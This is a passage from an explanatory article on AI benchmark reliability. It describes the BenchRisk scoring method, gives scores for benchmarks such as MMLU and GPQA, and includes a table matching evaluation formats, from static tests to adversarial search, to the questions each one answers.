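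This is a good reason to retire particular tests but a weaker argument against fixed questions in general, because an evaluator can write a new fixed test from recent examples of the work and keep some old questions to link the old and new scores. aiXamine could address its construct mixing by reporting its refusal and language tests separately, without changing any questions.

Evaluators also need a way to judge whether a particular benchmark is still reliable. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, propose a method called BenchRisk. From 26 benchmarks, they compiled 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce those risks. The calculation works as follows:

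1. Give each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and assume at first that it is certain to happen.
2. For each protective measure the benchmark uses, reduce the severity or likelihood by a set percentage.
3. Award points for the reduction in severity × likelihood.
4. Add up the points in each of five areas and rescale them so that 100 means the benchmark has addressed all known risks.

For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can gradually tune a model to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark gets 0.56 points for the reduction.

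| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |

Only two benchmarks, AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI, scored above 28 for longevity, which measures how well a test is protected against losing its value over time. Most benchmark makers publish their questions so that other researchers can repeat the test and compare results, but this also makes leaks more likely. Keeping the questions secret protects the test but limits outside auditing, one of the main advantages of a static benchmark.

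The BenchRisk scores are expert estimates. When five of the researchers independently assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. AILuminate, which has the highest overall score, also shares an author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with people on seven benchmarks, but say the sample is far too small for conclusions. The list of failures is probably more useful than the totals, since a benchmark can have a decent average despite one fatal weakness. WinoGrande, for example, has the third-highest average, 51, but a longevity score of 4.

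### Which format answers which question?

An evaluator should start from the decision to be made, because each one needs a different test and different figures.

| Practical question | Suitable format | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which model should I choose for a known task? | A static test built from examples of that task | Score differences with margins of error, results by category, range across reasonable wordings and set-ups |
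| Which model's replies do people prefer? | Pairwise comparison by people like the intended users | Wins, losses and ties, number of votes, margins of error, effect of length and style |
| Did an update break something? | The same static items, run several times on both versions | Items that changed in each direction, compared with changes between reruns of the old version |
| Can the model finish long tasks reliably? | A multi-step test with repeated attempts | Success rate by task length, pass^k, causes of failure |
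| Which of many models deserve a closer look? | An adaptive test | Ability estimates with standard errors, number of items, stopping rule |
| How often will ordinary users meet a failure? | A random sample of realistic use | Failure rate with its margin of error, broken down by severity |
| How bad is the worst case? | Adversarial search, with the same attackers and number of attempts for every model | Most serious failures found, success rate per request, attempts allowed, the judge's error rates |
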